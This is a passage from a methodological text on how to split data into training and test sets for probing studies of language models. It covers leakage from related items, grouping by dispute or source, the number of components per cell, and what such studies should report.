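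Among the highest-grade training queries, 79% for medical urgency and 54% for psychological urgency had their own low-grade version. Most of the rest were paired with the average low-grade query from the same cluster. Topic sensitivity had no matched pairs, and 82% of its high-grade queries were paired with a single average over all topics. A query's topic explained 81% of the variation in the sensitivity score, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency scores.

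Řeháček and colleagues attribute the weak sensitivity probe to the missing pairs. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't clean, because sensitivity is by definition a property of the subject matter and should depend partly on topic. The pairs may also let a probe learn the rewriting model's style, if that style is recognisable. The real search logs contained only 28 queries with the highest medical urgency and two with the highest psychological urgency. The study reserved all of these for evaluation, so every training example at those grades was synthetic. A second model, which was not shown the intended grade, checked the rewrites, but a text-only baseline would still be worthwhile.

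In the legal dataset, a researcher could write two versions of each dispute that differ in one material fact, such as whether a taxpayer who filed late had a valid extension. The researcher should vary which fact changes from dispute to dispute, or its wording will reveal the label. Both versions of a dispute must stay on the same side of the split, because splitting such pairs by row can reduce accuracy to far below chance.

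The plan also needs a minimum number of components per cell. K-fold cross-validation with at least r components of a cell in each fold requires rK components. A single split with a 20% test share requires about 5r if the components are equal in size. Researchers can choose r based on the precision they need for each family. For an accuracy of 0.80, a correlation of 0.5 between cases in the same dispute and a standard error of 0.10, the test set needs ten disputes with five cases each. Doubling the number of cases per dispute only reduces this to nine disputes.

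### The dispute over strict grouping

Researchers disagree about whether related items must always stay together. Supporters of strict grouping argue that a probe can score well on an ungrouped split by recognising the source of an item. Younes and colleagues compared both kinds of split for twelve ways of turning a table into a vector. On one synthetic label, the accuracy of a method that represents the table's cells as a graph fell from 0.72 to 0.40 when the split kept views of the same table together, while a method that uses only column names and types stayed at 0.88. The two kinds of split also ranked the methods differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.51 on synthetic data and 0.39 on real data.

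The choice of split can matter a lot in a particular case even when it makes little difference on average. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies models that read sequences from a random process with hidden states. The probes estimate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities change slowly along a sequence, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² was 0.986 with random positions, 0.970 with separate stretches of a sequence and 0.976 with new sequences. For one combination, the figures were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74. With the stricter splits, R² also fell steadily as one parameter of that process increased, a trend that the random split had obscured. Some of the drop between the random and stricter splits may reflect poorer coverage instead of leakage,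 because one stretch of a slow process might visit only a few states.

One objection to strict grouping is that it can remove a class from training. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) keeps each speaker's recordings together when its probes predict numerical properties of speech, but not when they identify the speaker, because a probe can't name a speaker who is missing from its training data. The study describes the speaker-identification score as performance on known speakers. The objection is right here, as it was for identifying source tables, because the task is to recognise the source.

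Grouping the tax cases leaves both classes in training, because every other family contains positive and negative labels. It does remove one label from the tax cases used for training. An ungrouped split would restore that label, but the probe could then score well by recognising which of the two tax components a case belongs to. It is better to report no score for new tax cases than to use such a split.

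Grouping can shrink the training set when the researcher has to repair a giant component or separate both cases and templates, though keeping components whole doesn't delete any items by itself. A smaller training set may lower the score for reasons unrelated to leakage. The researcher can estimate this effect by training another probe on a random sample of the same size from the ungrouped training set. Losing data is a good reason to reconsider weak relations, such as a similarity threshold that joins unrelated texts, but known paraphrases should stay on the same side of the split if the study claims performance on new cases.

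Finally, a grouped test may be harder than the study's question requires. Baygin and colleagues present constructed results for eye scans from 200 patients, two eyes each, in which accuracy is 95.0% when the eyes are split individually and 81.5% when both eyes of a patient stay together. The lower figure is the right estimate for new patients. If doctors have already diagnosed one eye and want a prediction for the other, placing a patient's eyes on opposite sides of the split can be appropriate. Likewise, a probe that will only monitor new messages written in six known templates doesn't need to be tested on a seventh.

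Whether to group strictly therefore depends mostly on the intended use. Probing studies usually make claims about new sources, which call for strict grouping. An ungrouped test is appropriate if future data will come from the same sources and the study says so. A researcher interested in both uses can report two separately labeled scores, but shouldn't average them, because they measure performance on different kinds of data.

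### What to report

Baygin and colleagues consider it insufficient to state that a study used ten-fold cross-validation. Readers also need the independent unit, the class counts, the selection procedure and the way the scores were combined. A probing study with grouped items and issue families needs a few more details. For the single split of the four legal families that passed, the report could contain:

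| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | New cases in contract, injury, employment and privacy; tax excluded before training because each label has only one component |
| Relations | Same dispute, including appeals; Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85 for three-word sequences |
| Components per cell, training and test | Contract 12 and 3, injury 10 and 2, employment 6 and 2, privacy 2 and 1, with both labels in every component |
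| Achieved imbalance | Test cases against target: contract 18 and 18, injury 10 and 12, employment 10 and 8, privacy 5 and 6 |
| Leakage rate | 0 of 43 test cases under these relations, with the method and result of a second search for relatives |
| Results | Score, number of cases and number of components for each family; overall score with its weighting and an interval from resampling components |
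| Splits tried | 1,000 drawn before training to describe the possible splits; the first one used; none replaced |

The leakage rate means little unless the study also states which relations it used to link items, because a study that links only identical texts will report zero even if its test set is full of paraphrases of training items. A study that deliberately uses an ungrouped split should also report the rate, so readers can see how many test items had relatives in training.

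A study that reports results by issue family should include the poor ones. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* reports negative R² values instead of dropping them or setting them to zero. For each task, it also uses the same folds for every layer, so a difference between two layers can't come from a change of split.

The list of splits should include abandoned ones, with the reason for abandoning each and any scores the researcher saw before doing so. The researcher should also report layers and probe types rejected on the test set, with the same details. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 models each have a true accuracy of 86% and their errors are independent, the best will score 91.2% on average on a test set of 200 cases. A reader who knows only the best score cannot correct for its selection from 50.
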